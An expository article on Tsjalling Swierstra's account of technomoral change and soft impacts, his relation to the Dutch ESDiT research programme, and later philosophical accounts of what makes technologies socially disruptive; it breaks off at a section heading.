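# Tsjalling Swierstra and the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies Programme

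## Swierstra's account of technomoral change and soft impacts, 2007 to 2015

Tsjalling Swierstra is a philosopher at Maastricht University who studies how technology and morality change each other. The Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies programme (ESDiT) is a ten-year Dutch research programme on how technologies such as AI and robotics unsettle societies, morals and concepts. It began in 2020 and is led from the University of Twente. According to his Maastricht University career page, *Prof Dr T.E. Swierstra*, Swierstra joined Twente's philosophy department in 1996 and coined the term "technomoral change" there. He became a full professor in Maastricht in 2010.

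Technomoral change is the process in which technology and morality shape each other. Morality's influence on technology is uncontroversial, since people build values such as safety and sustainability into their machines. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, concentrated on technology's influence on morality. He thought most ethicists ignored this influence because they feared that admitting moral change meant admitting relativism.

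### Hard and soft impacts

Governments have their own reasons for overlooking technology's effect on morality. Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's 'Soft' Impacts*, traces these to technology assessment, the practice of estimating what a technology will do before or after its release. Assessors wanted results that policymakers could not dismiss, so they came to count an effect as a technological risk only if they could quantify it, practically everyone agreed it was harmful, and the technology had directly caused it. A reactor explosion meets all three conditions, so it is a hard impact.

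Soft impacts are qualitative, people disagree about their value, and users help to bring them about. For example, some people complain that Facebook devalues friendship. This loss has no unit of measurement, many people would deny that it has occurred, and Facebook's users helped cause any change that did occur. An impact can also meet some of these conditions but not others. Someone may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified organism will spread in the wild without knowing whether the spread would be bad.

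Swierstra uses the distinction between hard and soft impacts without endorsing it. He regards it as largely rhetorical, a way for policymakers and technology companies to decide which effects they will take responsibility for. Swierstra and te Molder (2012) had already argued in *Risk and Soft Impacts* that "hard" suggests objectivity while "soft" suggests emotion and partisanship, which makes soft impacts easy to dismiss. Which impacts count as hard also changes over time. Engineers and officials once took "unnatural" to be a plain description of harm but now hardly react to it, while sustainability has gone from a soft concern to a hard one.

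Worries about soft impacts date back to Plato's complaint that writing would ruin memory. According to Swierstra, they received less attention when industrialisation made injury and pollution the urgent problems, and two developments are now reviving them. The first is affluence, because people who no longer struggle for food and safety give more attention to friendship, recognition and self-development, where harm is harder to define and the person affected is partly responsible. The second is that technology has moved out of the factory and into bodies, homes and relationships, with the spread of "intimate" technologies such as deep brain stimulation, mobile phones and robots that look like people. He offers both explanations as hypotheses, without data to test them.

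He then sets out three normative challenges. Soft impacts are morally ambiguous, they are hard to describe in advance, and it is unclear how a society should come to terms with them when its own standards are in question. The ambiguity is the most fundamental challenge. Assessing a hard impact is mostly a matter of fact because the moral question is already settled, since nobody wants poisoned rivers, whereas the moral question about a soft impact is still open. Sometimes this is only because two values conflict, as privacy and security do over surveillance. But an intimate technology can also change the standards people would use to judge it, which is a case of technomoral change.

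### How technology unsettles morality

Swierstra's 2013 paper starts from the American pragmatist John Dewey's distinction between morality and ethics. Morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing. For example, someone who weighs up whether to kill an irritating colleague already has something wrong with him, even if he decides against it. Ethics is the reflection that begins when a routine stops working. A new technology can destabilise a routine in this way. People then argue, and they may adopt a new routine, reaffirm the old one, or fail to agree. When a routine settles again, Swierstra speaks of restabilisation.

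Swierstra's main example is the contraceptive pill. Before its introduction, the dominant morality in the Netherlands confined sex to marriage and reproduction, and guarded women's sexuality more closely than men's. People followed this morality partly out of belief and partly because a woman who broke the rule risked an unwanted pregnancy and, if unmarried, disgrace. The pill removed much of that risk. Defenders of chastity now had to argue for it, and religious authorities did so by warning of female licentiousness.

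To explain how such changes come about, Swierstra borrows from the philosophy of technological mediation, which studies how devices come between people and their world. It separates a hermeneutic dimension (how people interpret the world) from an existential one (what they can do in it). On the hermeneutic side he lists three mechanisms:

- Technology reveals or hides the consequences of actions. Offering a guest a cigarette was good manners until X-rays and computer-aided statistics exposed the link with cancer. Central heating works the other way, because it hides where the energy comes from.
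- It brings affected parties into view or removes them from it. Television made distant hunger visible, and medical technology did the same for the embryo. Long-range weapons put the victim out of sight, though a drone operator who watches a target for days may form an unwanted bond with it.
- It upsets pictures of the world and of the human place in it. Galileo's telescope is the classic case. Brain research that bears on guilt and responsibility is a current one.

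The existential mechanisms all begin with a new possibility for action. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning man, but may acquire one by learning to swim. New abilities therefore create new duties and rights and redistribute responsibility. He cites a 1996 Dutch case in which the parents of Kelly, a severely handicapped child, sued a hospital because the gynaecologist had thought prenatal testing unnecessary despite the family's history.

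New abilities also change the questions people ask about what makes a good life and the answers they give. Parents of a disabled child could once treat the birth as fate and try to find meaning in it. Now that embryo testing exists, declining the test is also a choice, and others may ask the parents to justify it. This makes the technology harder to refuse, even though nobody forces them to use it.

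The pill fits the existential side best. It turned children from something people received into something they planned, and it made women more accountable for their pregnancies. By separating sex from reproduction, it also reopened the question of what sex was for. Unlike the X-ray, it revealed no hidden fact. Still, Swierstra warns against relying too heavily on his division, because when people discover they can change a condition, they start to see it differently, often as unjust. He also notes that the pill's effects are not fixed. In a patriarchal marriage, it could leave a wife worse off, since she could no longer refuse sex by pointing to the risk of pregnancy.

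The account so far treats norms one at a time, which Swierstra calls a gross oversimplification. He pictures morality as a force field in which many norms and values pull against one another. People differ less in which values they hold than in how they rank them, and the ranking shows only when they have to choose. A technology can change how strong a norm is or how many people feel its pull, and a change in one norm shifts others. For example, Dutch general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives partly because they often failed, which led to abortions. The pill was reliable, so the wish to prevent abortions became a reason to prescribe it. In the decades that followed, women's sexual autonomy became a firm principle, and marital rape, which the law had treated as impossible, became a crime.

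The force-field picture also accounts for what stayed the same. The dominant outlook changed, but many Dutch people went on living by the morals of the 1950s, and others had held the later views long before the pill. The picture's weakness is that it makes cause and effect hard to trace. Swierstra's history of the pill draws on a single article in a Dutch medical journal, and he does not try to separate the pill's contribution from that of feminism. He admits that even the direction of an effect can be unclear. For example, he cannot say whether a capsule of artificial blood that allows a bride to pass as a virgin undermines the norm of virginity or prolongs it by sparing everyone a confrontation.

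### Moral resilience and technomoral learning

Swierstra concludes that modern societies cannot avoid moral destabilisation, because they keep producing new technology. People find it hard to trust each other when they are unsure which norms apply, but destabilisation is also an opportunity for moral improvement. He therefore recommends moral resilience, an attitude that is "simultaneously robust and flexible", instead of rigidity. He thinks promoters and critics of technology both hinder this by arguing over whether an invention will serve or damage existing values, without considering that the values themselves might need revision.

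Technomoral learning means being willing to look for moral as well as technical solutions to pressing problems. Swierstra's example is organ transplantation. Surgeons could not take vital organs from living donors, but the organs were useless once all bodily functions had ceased. The definition of "brain death", a moral innovation, allowed surgeons to take organs while they were still usable. A technical innovation followed, the drug cyclosporin, which suppresses the immune reaction against a transplant. Transplants became routine, patients began to claim them as a right, and donor organs ran short. Proposals to end the shortage are again both technical, such as artificial organs, and moral, such as a rule that only registered donors may receive organs.

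The same history shows that morality does not always give way to technology. Swierstra, van de Bovenkamp and Trappenburg (2010) argue in *Forging a Fit between Technology and Morality* that bodily integrity and self-determination proved so robust in the Dutch debate that they contribute to the scarcity of organs. Transplantation could save more lives if people relaxed these two old principles.

### Anticipating change: NEST-ethics and the obesity pill

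This kind of learning is easier before a technology is established, which raises Swierstra's second challenge of how to describe a soft impact in advance. For hard impacts, assessors multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Soft impacts are changes in practices such as nursing or bringing up children, and Swierstra argues that only stories can convey them. When he asks his students to write down the norms they follow in his class, they list "be on time" and "turn off your phone", which somebody regularly breaks, but overlook the rest. Researchers therefore cannot fully describe a practice before they imagine the technology in it, because many of the norms become noticeable only when they do.

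Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink proposed a method in a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009). The method draws on "NEST-ethics", the ethics of new and emerging science and technology. In 2007, Swierstra and the technology researcher Arie Rip had found that public arguments about new technologies follow much the same patterns whatever the technology, and had listed these patterns.

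Most of the arguments concern consequences, rights, justice or the good life. A promise of benefits can be answered in four standard ways: the promise is hype, the side effects will outweigh the gains, there is a better way to the same end, or the end is not worth having. An appeal to a right or principle can also be answered in four ways: the principle is wrong, it does not apply here, it supports the opposite conclusion, or another principle outranks it. Disputes about justice are about whether benefits will trickle down to the poor. Disputes about the good life are between those who wish to master nature and those who want to respect limits. The remaining arguments are about technology and morality in general. Promoters say that society has accepted similar things before or will get used to this one, and opponents warn of a slippery slope. The 2009 chapter gives each argument a code so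 that scenario writers can use the inventory as a checklist.

The test case was an imaginary drug, based on genomics, that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. The story has four stages: the existing situation, the arrival of the technology, conflict and closure. At the start, some people in the Netherlands blame obesity on weak will, while others blame an unhealthy environment that they think the state should change. When the pill arrives, its promoters promise better health and lower costs. Believers in willpower object that people can now buy a lean body instead of earning it. Those who favour public policy object that the pill will draw attention away from the unhealthy environment and that the poor will not be able to afford it. Promoters answer that self-control was only a substitute for an effective medicine.

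Closure is the most speculative stage, and the method offers two guides to it. First, general principles such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm change slowly, their applications in a field such as medicine change faster, and verdicts on particular cases change fastest. Second, norms gain support when a technology makes them easier to follow. On this basis, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink imagine doctors giving the pill first to the pathologically obese. The boundary between disease and bad habit then blurs, people buy the drug over the internet, and it becomes a lifestyle product. Obesity is no longer seen as a sin, exercise looks like a waste of time, and pleasure no longer brings punishment. They call this outcome "the liberation of fun" and present it as one of several possible endings and a proof of principle for the method.

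Weight-loss drugs now allow a rough comparison with the scenario. In *Weighty Matters*, Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) object to treating drugs such as Ozempic as the solution to a socially produced problem, because this makes structural remedies seem less urgent. The policy camp in the scenario makes a similar argument. The match is only modest evidence for the method, since critics of medicine were making this kind of complaint well before 2009, but the method's only claim is that old arguments return. The scenario's ending matches less well, because Ozempic works largely by reducing appetite and so has not freed people to eat without limit.

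Swierstra extended the approach in two directions. Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) explored how genomics might change moral and political debate about obesity. In *Designing a Good Life*, Swierstra and Waelbers (2012) gave engineers a matrix for thinking through the social role of their products in advance.

### By which standard?

A scenario can show that morals might change, but not whether the change would be good. The third of Swierstra's challenges, which is also the main objection to his account, is how to judge such a change when moral standards shift along with technology. By the dominant morals of the 1950s, the pill did the damage that its critics feared. By today's morals, it helped to emancipate women, but those morals are partly a product of the pill, so using them to judge it seems biased.

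He rejects two quick answers. One is "presentism", which means always judging by current morals, as if later generations will have learned nothing. The other is "futurism", which means always judging by later morals, as if people today see nothing more clearly than their descendants will. The 2009 chapter argues for taking the present seriously because people who deliberate before a technology is in place still have alternatives. Afterwards, people acquire interests in it and rights to it, and their morality hardens around it. But the chapter concedes that we are "unable to jump our moral shadows", since current technologies also shape the judgment of those who deliberate beforehand.

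Swierstra also declines to appeal to timeless principles, which he thinks would discourage the openness that a changing culture needs. Maastricht University describes his ethics as anti-foundationalist and "Heracleitan", after the Greek philosopher of flux. He draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer to argue that people can learn morally without a fixed point, provided they meet perspectives that conflict with their own and make them question their prejudices. A scenario supplies such a perspective when history has not yet done so. In the 2015 paper he compares the task to living with an adolescent child or with neighbours, where a single yes or no settles little and the parties keep renegotiating. He calls this "coping" and denies that it is relativism.

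Swierstra's answer explains how people can criticise their morals without standing outside them, but it gives no test for telling learning from habituation. If a society debates the obesity pill at length and ends up approving of what the pill has made convenient, it may have learned something, or its resistance may simply have worn down. The robust principles do not provide a test either, because in his own scenario people reinterpret autonomy, justice and the avoidance of harm until all of them favour the pill. He also writes that technology can lead to "more or better morals", for instance by widening the circle of those who count, but "better" presupposes a standard that he has not defended. A regulator deciding whether to license the pill would gain from his account a fuller view of what is at stake and a reason to revisit the decision later, but would have to find the grounds for the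 decision elsewhere.

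## The founding of the programme and Swierstra's place in it, 2019 to 2025

ESDiT starts from a problem close to the one Swierstra left open, that technology can change the standards people use to judge it. In August 2019, a Dutch consortium won €17.9 million to revise concepts such as autonomy, justice and responsibility, which its members thought new technologies were putting in doubt. The money came from Gravitation, the Dutch government's ten-year funding scheme for research consortia, which the research council NWO runs. According to the University of Twente's announcement, *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, no philosophy project had won a Gravitation grant before.

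Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at Twente, was the main applicant and became the programme's leader. His five co-applicants were Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente, Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of TU Delft, Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht University and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of TU Eindhoven. The seven participating institutions were these four universities, Wageningen University & Research, Leiden University and University Medical Center Utrecht. Swierstra was not an applicant, and Maastricht University was not one of the seven institutions. Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research* records that a Maastricht professor led another winning project in the same round, on mental disorders.

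The participating institutions added their own money, bringing the combined budget to €27 million, according to a job advertisement for the programme on AcademicTransfer. ESDiT began in January 2020, runs until December 2029 and involves more than sixty researchers.

### The reflective turn

In a project description, TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the applicants wrote that they expected AI, robotics, synthetic biology and geo-engineering to transform everyday life and social institutions. They thought society might need some of this disruption to deal with problems such as climate change. Ethicists evaluate such changes with concepts such as autonomy, responsibility, democracy and naturalness, but the applicants argued that the same technologies challenge those concepts. For example, someone who objects that a synthetic organism is unnatural relies on a distinction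 between nature and artefact that the organism makes harder to draw. The applicants concluded that ethicists had to rethink such concepts, and called this a "reflective turn" in the ethics of technology.

Philosophy of technology had already taken an "empirical turn" and a "policy turn", Brey told Rueda Etxebarria and Ausín in *Interview with Philip Brey* (2021). He said the field had been mostly theoretical until about the 1990s, then moved towards empirical and applied work, partly because European grants favoured it. Brey thought this had left too little work on the foundations and that the field risked fragmenting. He complained that many newcomers to AI ethics applied conventional approaches and ignored decades of work on other technologies. ESDiT gave him and his colleagues ten years to return to the foundations.

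Swierstra had done both kinds of work. Maastricht University lists reports and scenarios that he wrote with money from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology assessment body, and a 2008 grant to introduce policymakers to NEST-ethics. His account of technomoral change is the kind of theory that Brey found scarce.

The reflective turn overlaps with that account but differs in emphasis. Swierstra mostly traced changes in norms, such as who may have sex and who must answer for a pregnancy. The applicants also discussed values, but they focused mostly on concepts. They were more ambitious about the remedy. Swierstra recommended "coping", whereas Brey said in the 2019 announcement that "we must first update these concepts and values" and then use them to study technology. This plan faces the same difficulty Swierstra had met. To update the concept of autonomy, philosophers need some idea of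 what would make the new version better, and that idea may itself be a product of the technologies they want to assess. The applicants promised new concepts but did not explain in the project description how they would choose between rival versions.

They divided the work into four research lines. Three cover human beings, nature and society, the domains they expected the technologies to affect. The fourth combines the methods of the other three and works out what they imply for ethics and philosophy as a whole. According to Wageningen University's *NWO Gravitation program on Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDIT)*, Vincent Blok coordinates the nature line, which includes doctoral projects on synthetic biology and biomimicry (the imitation of nature in design). Brey's example for politics was the internet. People first expected it to strengthen democracy, but he thought social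 media, combined with data analytics and AI, had come to threaten democracy by spreading misinformation.

ESDiT's leader, Brey, also had his own method for studying the future, "anticipatory technology ethics", and expected the programme to use it. The method uses forecasts to find ethical issues at three levels: the technology in general, particular products, and particular uses. For robotics, an ethicist would consider robots as such, then humanoid robots or micro-robots, then robots in hospitals or in war. ESDiT therefore did not need Swierstra in order to study the future. But Brey described his method in the interview as forecasting products and applications, whereas Swierstra's obesity pill study also tried to forecast how people's moral views would change once they had the product.

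### The evidence on a formal role

Swierstra might have joined after 2019 or held a smaller position. He is not among the project members listed in the University of Twente's *ESDIT* or the participants listed by TU Delft. This proves little, because each university was recording its own part of the programme and had no particular reason to include a professor from Maastricht.

The programme's textbook, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (Van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023), is better evidence because it covers the whole consortium. Swierstra is not among the 32 contributors whose biographies it includes, the four ESDiT fellows the editors thank for helping without writing chapters, or the twelve current and former management board members named at the end of the foreword. Working in Maastricht would not have ruled him out, since some contributors worked outside the seven institutions,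 in Munich and at a college in the United States.

The list of twelve board members may be incomplete. It does not include the ethicist Marcus Düwell, who sat on the programme's board from 2019 to 2020, according to *NWO*, Utrecht University's record of his memberships. Either the editors left him out or he belonged to a different board.

ESDiT also has a scientific advisory board, where one might expect to find a senior professor from another university. The University of Illinois announced that its professor Colleen Murphy had joined the board but named no other members. Maastricht University's list of Swierstra's outside positions includes a national committee on genetic modification, an NWO committee on responsible innovation and the journal on responsible innovation that he co-founded. Neither this list nor the list of his grants mentions ESDiT. Both lists may be out of date, since the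 list of positions is undated and the latest grant listed is from 2015.

None of these sources shows that Swierstra had a formal role in ESDiT, supervised its doctoral students or wrote papers with its members. This does not prove that he did none of them, especially as membership lists rarely mention outside supervisors. But if he had been one of the programme's leading members, his name would probably appear in the textbook.

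### Older ties to ESDiT's researchers

Several people and institutions behind ESDiT had connections with Swierstra before the programme existed. His oldest connection was with Twente's philosophy department, where he developed the idea of technomoral change and set up a research line on the ethics and politics of emerging technologies. Brey, who now leads ESDiT from the same department, very likely knows the idea. But Swierstra had moved to Maastricht nine years before the grant, and his earlier post did not give him a place in the consortium.

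Another link is Düwell, whom Utrecht University named in 2019 as one of ESDiT's research leaders. He and Paul Sollie had edited the 2009 volume that contained *Exploring techno-moral change*, the obesity pill study by Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink. Düwell had therefore helped to publish Swierstra's method, but this does not show that he agreed with it or argued for using it in the programme.

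Swierstra is also an affiliate member of the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology (4TU.Ethics), which connects ethicists at the universities of Delft, Eindhoven, Twente and Wageningen. ESDiT describes itself as closely affiliated with this centre, and the two share people and events. Brey was the centre's scientific director from 2013 to 2017. In November 2019, two months before ESDiT began, the centre held a conference in Eindhoven with the same title as the programme, as TU Eindhoven's *Ethics of socially disruptive technologies* records. The centre and ESDiT later announced joint conferences at Twente for October 2024 and in Wageningen for November 2026.

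However, an affiliate of the centre is not automatically a member of ESDiT. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, also an affiliate, introduces himself as an ESDiT researcher in his profile, 4TU.Ethics' *Jeroen Hopster*. 4TU.Ethics' *Tsjalling Swierstra* contains no such statement, but it may predate the programme, since it still lists Swierstra as chair of Maastricht's philosophy department, a post he gave up in 2020.

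### Contacts from 2021 to 2025

On 12 and 13 October 2021, about forty scholars met in Delft to discuss how values and technologies change each other. The keynote speakers were Swierstra, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum and the anthropologist Webb Keane. Vetter (2021), in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, reports that Swierstra spoke about "technologically induced moral change" and proposed studying it as a force field of changing relationships. He compared these relationships to the way keys and levers work together on a DJ's mixing console.

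The comparison makes his older picture of morality easier to understand. When a DJ turns up one channel, the others become harder to hear, even though nobody has touched them. In the same way, a technology that strengthens one value can weaken the pull of another without giving anyone a reason to reject it. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because nobody controls a society's morals the way a DJ controls a console.

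TU Delft's *Deadline registration* shows that this conference was part of ValueChange, a project funded by the European Research Council (ERC), and was not held by ESDiT. But some people worked on both. Steffen Steinert, who handled enquiries about the conference, is on Delft's list of ESDiT participants. Van de Poel, one of ESDiT's co-applicants, had discussed the ERC research two years earlier with Delft Design for Values (2019) and asked whether some values should never change. At the conference, he and Tristan de Wildt presented a computer simulation of how a society's values shift when a technology causes moral problems.

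Other talks were closer to Swierstra's work. Julia Hermann, a member of ESDiT's management board, gave a talk with Katharina Bauer about care robots for the elderly. They argued that people should learn "moral resilience", the attitude Swierstra had recommended in 2013. Boenink, his co-author on the obesity pill study, gave a talk with Olya Kudina, who is on Delft's ESDiT list. They recommended four methods for studying changing values, including technomoral scenarios, and used the Dutch coronavirus app CoronaMelder as a case study. They conceded that the methods were normatively inconclusive, meaning that a designer can use them to notice a change in values but not to judge whether it is welcome. Swierstra's own account has the same limitation. Some ESDiT researchers at the conference were therefore working with ideas and methods that he had helped to develop, but the ERC project had invited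 him to speak.

The most direct link is a 2022 paper by Hopster, Arora and colleagues, *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, which studied technology's role in moral revolutions, defined as radical changes in the morality of a group. ESDiT funded the work, and the nine authors had discussed it at an ESDiT colloquium. They thank Swierstra and two other scholars for "helpful conversations furthering this research". They found, among other things, that technology can stabilise or destabilise a moral system and can make morally important things visible or invisible, which is close to what Swierstra had argued in 2013. The acknowledgement establishes that ESDiT researchers consulted him on the subject he was best known for, but not which ideas came out of the conversations.

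Van de Poel and colleagues begin the textbook's first chapter with the contraceptive pill and cite Swierstra's 2013 paper and two other works for the claim that the pill changed society. This is evidence that they used his work, though only for an example that others had also discussed.

In 2025, Swierstra gave a seminar in Nijmegen at iHub, Radboud University's research hub on digitalisation and society. iHub's announcement, *Seminar*, gives the date as 14 October, although the page's web address contains 2 June. In his abstract, Swierstra argued that the ethics of technology has to be partly speculative, because the effects of a new technology lie mostly in the future, but that ethicists can avoid empty speculation by drawing on what happened with earlier technologies. One lesson he took from the past is that technologies have soft impacts, including the often overlooked one that they can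 "disrupt prevalent morality".

"Disrupt" is also ESDiT's word, whereas Swierstra wrote of destabilisation in his 2013 paper. He may have picked it up from the programme, but people had been calling technologies disruptive long before 2019, and he did not mention ESDiT in the abstract. He still said that technology disrupts morality, people's "existing ideas about right and wrong, good and bad", and did not mention the concepts that ESDiT had set out to revise.

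## What makes a technology socially disruptive: answers from 2021 to 2026

When ESDiT's founders named the programme, most scholars who used the word "disruptive" were following a theory about business. In *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021), Hopster proposed a broader definition, but it left open why some technologies throw a society's morals into confusion while others change them quietly. Other philosophers in and around the programme then took up that question, and several of them began with Swierstra's account of moral routines and tried to repair it.

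### Hopster's definition and criteria

The business theory comes from Clayton Christensen, who popularised the term "disruptive technology" in the 1990s. According to Christensen, a disruptive product at first looks worse than its rivals to most customers. It wins over a small group by being cheaper, simpler or more convenient, and later overtakes the established product. Small floppy disks did this, but in Christensen's view Uber did not, because it offered much the same service as existing taxis.

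Hopster objects that this theory covers only markets. It doesn't help describe how people keep up friendships online or how social media have changed political argument. Christensen's criteria also exclude cases that most people would call disruptive. In addition, business circles treat disruption as something to aim for. Hopster considers leaving the word "disruption" to business scholars but thinks this would cause confusion, since the public already uses it more broadly.

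Hopster defines social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or an entrenched state of affairs in a society. What breaks down may be a social relation, an institution, a way of gaining knowledge, a basic concept, a value, or the way people think and experience the world. A technology can be important without disrupting any of these. Cities depend on wastewater treatment, but it keeps existing practices going, so he calls it a socially sustaining technology. Green energy is harder to classify, because it lets people keep using a lot of energy while ending their reliance on fossil fuels. He argues that a technology can count as disruptive if it upsets one important equilibrium, even if it preserves others.

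Nearly every major technology upsets something, so a great deal depends on how disruptive it is. Hopster worked out seven criteria for this with Julia Hermann:

- **Depth:** whether the technology affects basic beliefs, values and concepts. AI challenges ideas about agency and responsibility, which the floppy disk never did.
- **Range:** how many areas of life it affects. Exoskeletons may change little outside the military, whereas blockchain could affect finance, government and industry.
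- **Valence:** how strongly people feel about the effects, whether for or against. An artificial womb would arouse stronger feelings than a better battery.
- **Ethical salience:** how much moral reflection it calls for. Coffee capsules raised questions about waste, but genome editing raises harder ones.
- **Uncertainty:** how hard the effects are to foresee, and how much moral and conceptual confusion they cause.
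- **Pace:** how quickly the change happens.
- **Reversibility:** how hard the change is to undo. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could alter the course of civilisation for centuries.

A technology need not meet all seven criteria. Hopster regards depth as a core criterion and reversibility as arguably a secondary one, but he leaves the other weights open, so the list does not determine whether a slow, deep change is more disruptive than a fast, shallow one. Later writers can pick the criteria that suit their case. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) calls robots capable of open-ended learning socially disruptive on the grounds that their effects will be profound and that developers cannot know most of them in advance. The list also favours changes that people notice. A technology that changed everyone's values without arousing feeling or debate would score low on several criteria.

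Hopster cites Swierstra once, pairing the 2013 paper with a book by Peter-Paul Verbeek to support the claim that technologies can change moral norms, values, identities and agency. He thus treats Swierstra's main subject as one of several things that a technology can disrupt. Hopster does not use the term "soft impacts" or sort effects into hard and soft, but he keeps part of the idea. Like Swierstra, he uses online friendship as an example and holds that the effect depends on both the technology and the society that takes it up.

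### Moral uncertainty and inquiry

Hopster's criteria measure how disruptive a technology is but don't explain why. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) looked for an explanation and found a gap in Swierstra's account. They imagine a world in which the contraceptive pill arrives and people exchange chastity for reproductive autonomy with no more trouble than getting used to a new city. In that world, a moral routine changes without disruption. Conversely, a chip for selecting the traits of one's children might unsettle people before anyone had used it or changed any routine. They also doubt that moral change always replaces one routine with another. Google Glass, a wearable device that overlays information on what the wearer sees, led to several coexisting conceptions of privacy.

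The first worry is the most damaging. Swierstra held that people begin to reflect when a routine stops working, but he did not explain why some failures lead to years of argument and others to a quick adjustment. The worry about a single passage applies more to his obesity pill scenario than to his picture of morality as a force field, in which some people can keep the old norms while others adopt new ones.

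Nickel and colleagues suggest that a change is disruptive when it causes moral uncertainty, so that people no longer know which values or norms apply, or how to apply them. In the historical cases, people did not know how to interpret their situation. This differs from doubt about which moral theory is correct, which is what philosophers have often meant by moral uncertainty. Because such uncertainty is distressing, it prompts moral inquiry, a shared search for concepts and values that could still end in agreement. The notion of inquiry comes from Dewey, from whom Swierstra had taken his account of routines.

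One of their cases is the early pregnancy test, a home test that came into use in the late 1970s. Until then, a woman who wanted medical confirmation needed a doctor to test her blood. Nickel and colleagues found several distinct uncertainties about its use in people's recollections and in the medical press. Many women took the test alone and decided what to do before telling anyone. Some doctors questioned whether patients could read the result, and in 1976 one practitioner called for legislation to limit the use of such "potentially dangerous kits". Health officials and magazines linked the test with promiscuity, so buying one exposed women to gossip, and many travelled to another town to get it. People were therefore renegotiating who had the authority to establish a pregnancy and what a woman might decide by herself.

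Not all of this evidence shows moral uncertainty. One man recalled sniffing the test his wife had handed him because he had no idea what it was, so his uncertainty was about the object. The practitioner who wanted legislation does not sound uncertain at all.

Brain death is a better case. After the mechanical ventilator came into use in the early 1950s, doctors had patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains showed no activity. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who replied that defining death was up to doctors. One American newspaper took this to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could withdraw treatment. A symposium in 1966 ended without agreement on whether to redefine death. A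 Harvard committee did not formulate the criteria that became authoritative until 1968.

Nickel and colleagues point out that Swierstra's account leaves out the ten to fifteen years of searching that came before the new definition of death, though they do not dispute that the definition opened the way to more transplants. Some of the searchers wanted to know how to treat a patient in an irreversible coma, or what a flat brain recording meant, and were not thinking about transplants. The question "is this patient dead?" was also both factual and moral, since the answer determined what doctors could do to the patient.

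Nickel and colleagues use the term "differential disruption" for the way a technology raises different moral questions for different people, depending on who controls it, who can use it and their position in society. For example, a woman could decide to buy a pregnancy test, but a comatose patient could not ask for a ventilator. Doctors worried about authority and standards, while users worried about what to do. The researchers found that debate among people further from the users was more political and involved less inquiry, because those people argued from fixed positions.

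This account keeps Swierstra's idea of moral routines and adds an explanation of what people experience when those routines fail. It does not use the term "soft impacts", although the pregnancy test's effect on relations between women and doctors would qualify as one. Its weak point is Nickel and colleagues' claim that whenever moral routines are disrupted "there is always a moment of moral uncertainty". They end by suggesting that social media disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty, since users divide into groups that no longer inquire together. If that is right, uncertainty explains only some disruptions.

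### The rule-following objection

Benedict Lane, a philosopher at TU Delft, presented a different objection at the October 2024 conference of ESDiT and 4TU.Ethics. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) calls the view of Nickel and colleagues the "epistemic account" and argues that it mistakes healthy moral inquiry for disruption. Science advances partly because rivals defend their theories stubbornly and at some personal risk. Moral inquiry also needs people with something at stake, because those with nothing to lose tend to overlook harm to others. He concludes that argument and distress are signs that inquiry is working, and do not by themselves show disruption. He also objects that the account treats collective uncertainty as the sum of individuals' private uncertainty, which leaves out what makes the disruption social.

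Lane's only objection to the epistemic account is that it misses a deeper kind of disruption. People can disagree usefully only if they already agree on how to apply their concepts and on what counts as a reason. He calls this "deep agreement" and defines social disruption as its breakdown. Before the ventilator, doctors might disagree about a patient's chances, but they agreed on what it meant for the patient to die. Afterwards they no longer agreed on this, and more information about the patient could not restore their agreement.

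Lane argues that earlier uses of the word "dead" left open how to describe the patient on the ventilator until people came to agree about it. A better grasp of the rule for using the word would not have given the doctors an answer. Lane rejects the view, which he calls "rules-as-rails", that a rule settles every future case in advance, as rails settle where a train will go. He uses an argument that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone works out 57 plus 68, having never added numbers this large. Her earlier sums do not prove that the rule she has been following gives 125 and not 5, since they fit many different rules. If she appeals to a second rule to interpret the first, the second needs interpreting too. Lane concludes that a community's shared practice determines what counts as going on "in the same way".

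Lane infers that a new technology is the occasion for a breakdown but not its cause, and that nobody can "get ahead" of social disruption. This would undermine both Swierstra's scenarios and Brey's anticipatory method, but the inference is too strong. Lane's argument rules out a guarantee that people will go on agreeing, but a scenario writer needs only a reasonable guess about where they might stop. Someone who knew that a machine could keep the heart beating in a patient without brain activity could have guessed that people were likely to stop agreeing on the definition of death.

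Lane says that if a community recovering from disruption eventually recognises a response as appropriate, that response counts as having been the right way to go on all along. He leaves it to ethics to judge whether the response is moral progress. But a society that had merely got used to Swierstra's obesity pill would have restored its deep agreement as fully as one that had learned something, so Lane is no better able than Swierstra to distinguish learning from habituation. He cites Swierstra only for the phrase "new and emerging science and technology" and does not discuss soft impacts.

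Nickel and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, but their 2022 paper contains part of one. Expecting critics to find the account "overly epistemic", they wrote that uncertainty need not be an explicit thought and often takes the form of unease. They also described disruption as an attempt to close a gap in people's shared concepts, and Fisher's remark about having no language is evidence of the sort of breakdown Lane has in mind. This brings the two accounts closer together but does not answer Lane's point that distress and argument also occur when inquiry is going well.

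### Several patterns of value change

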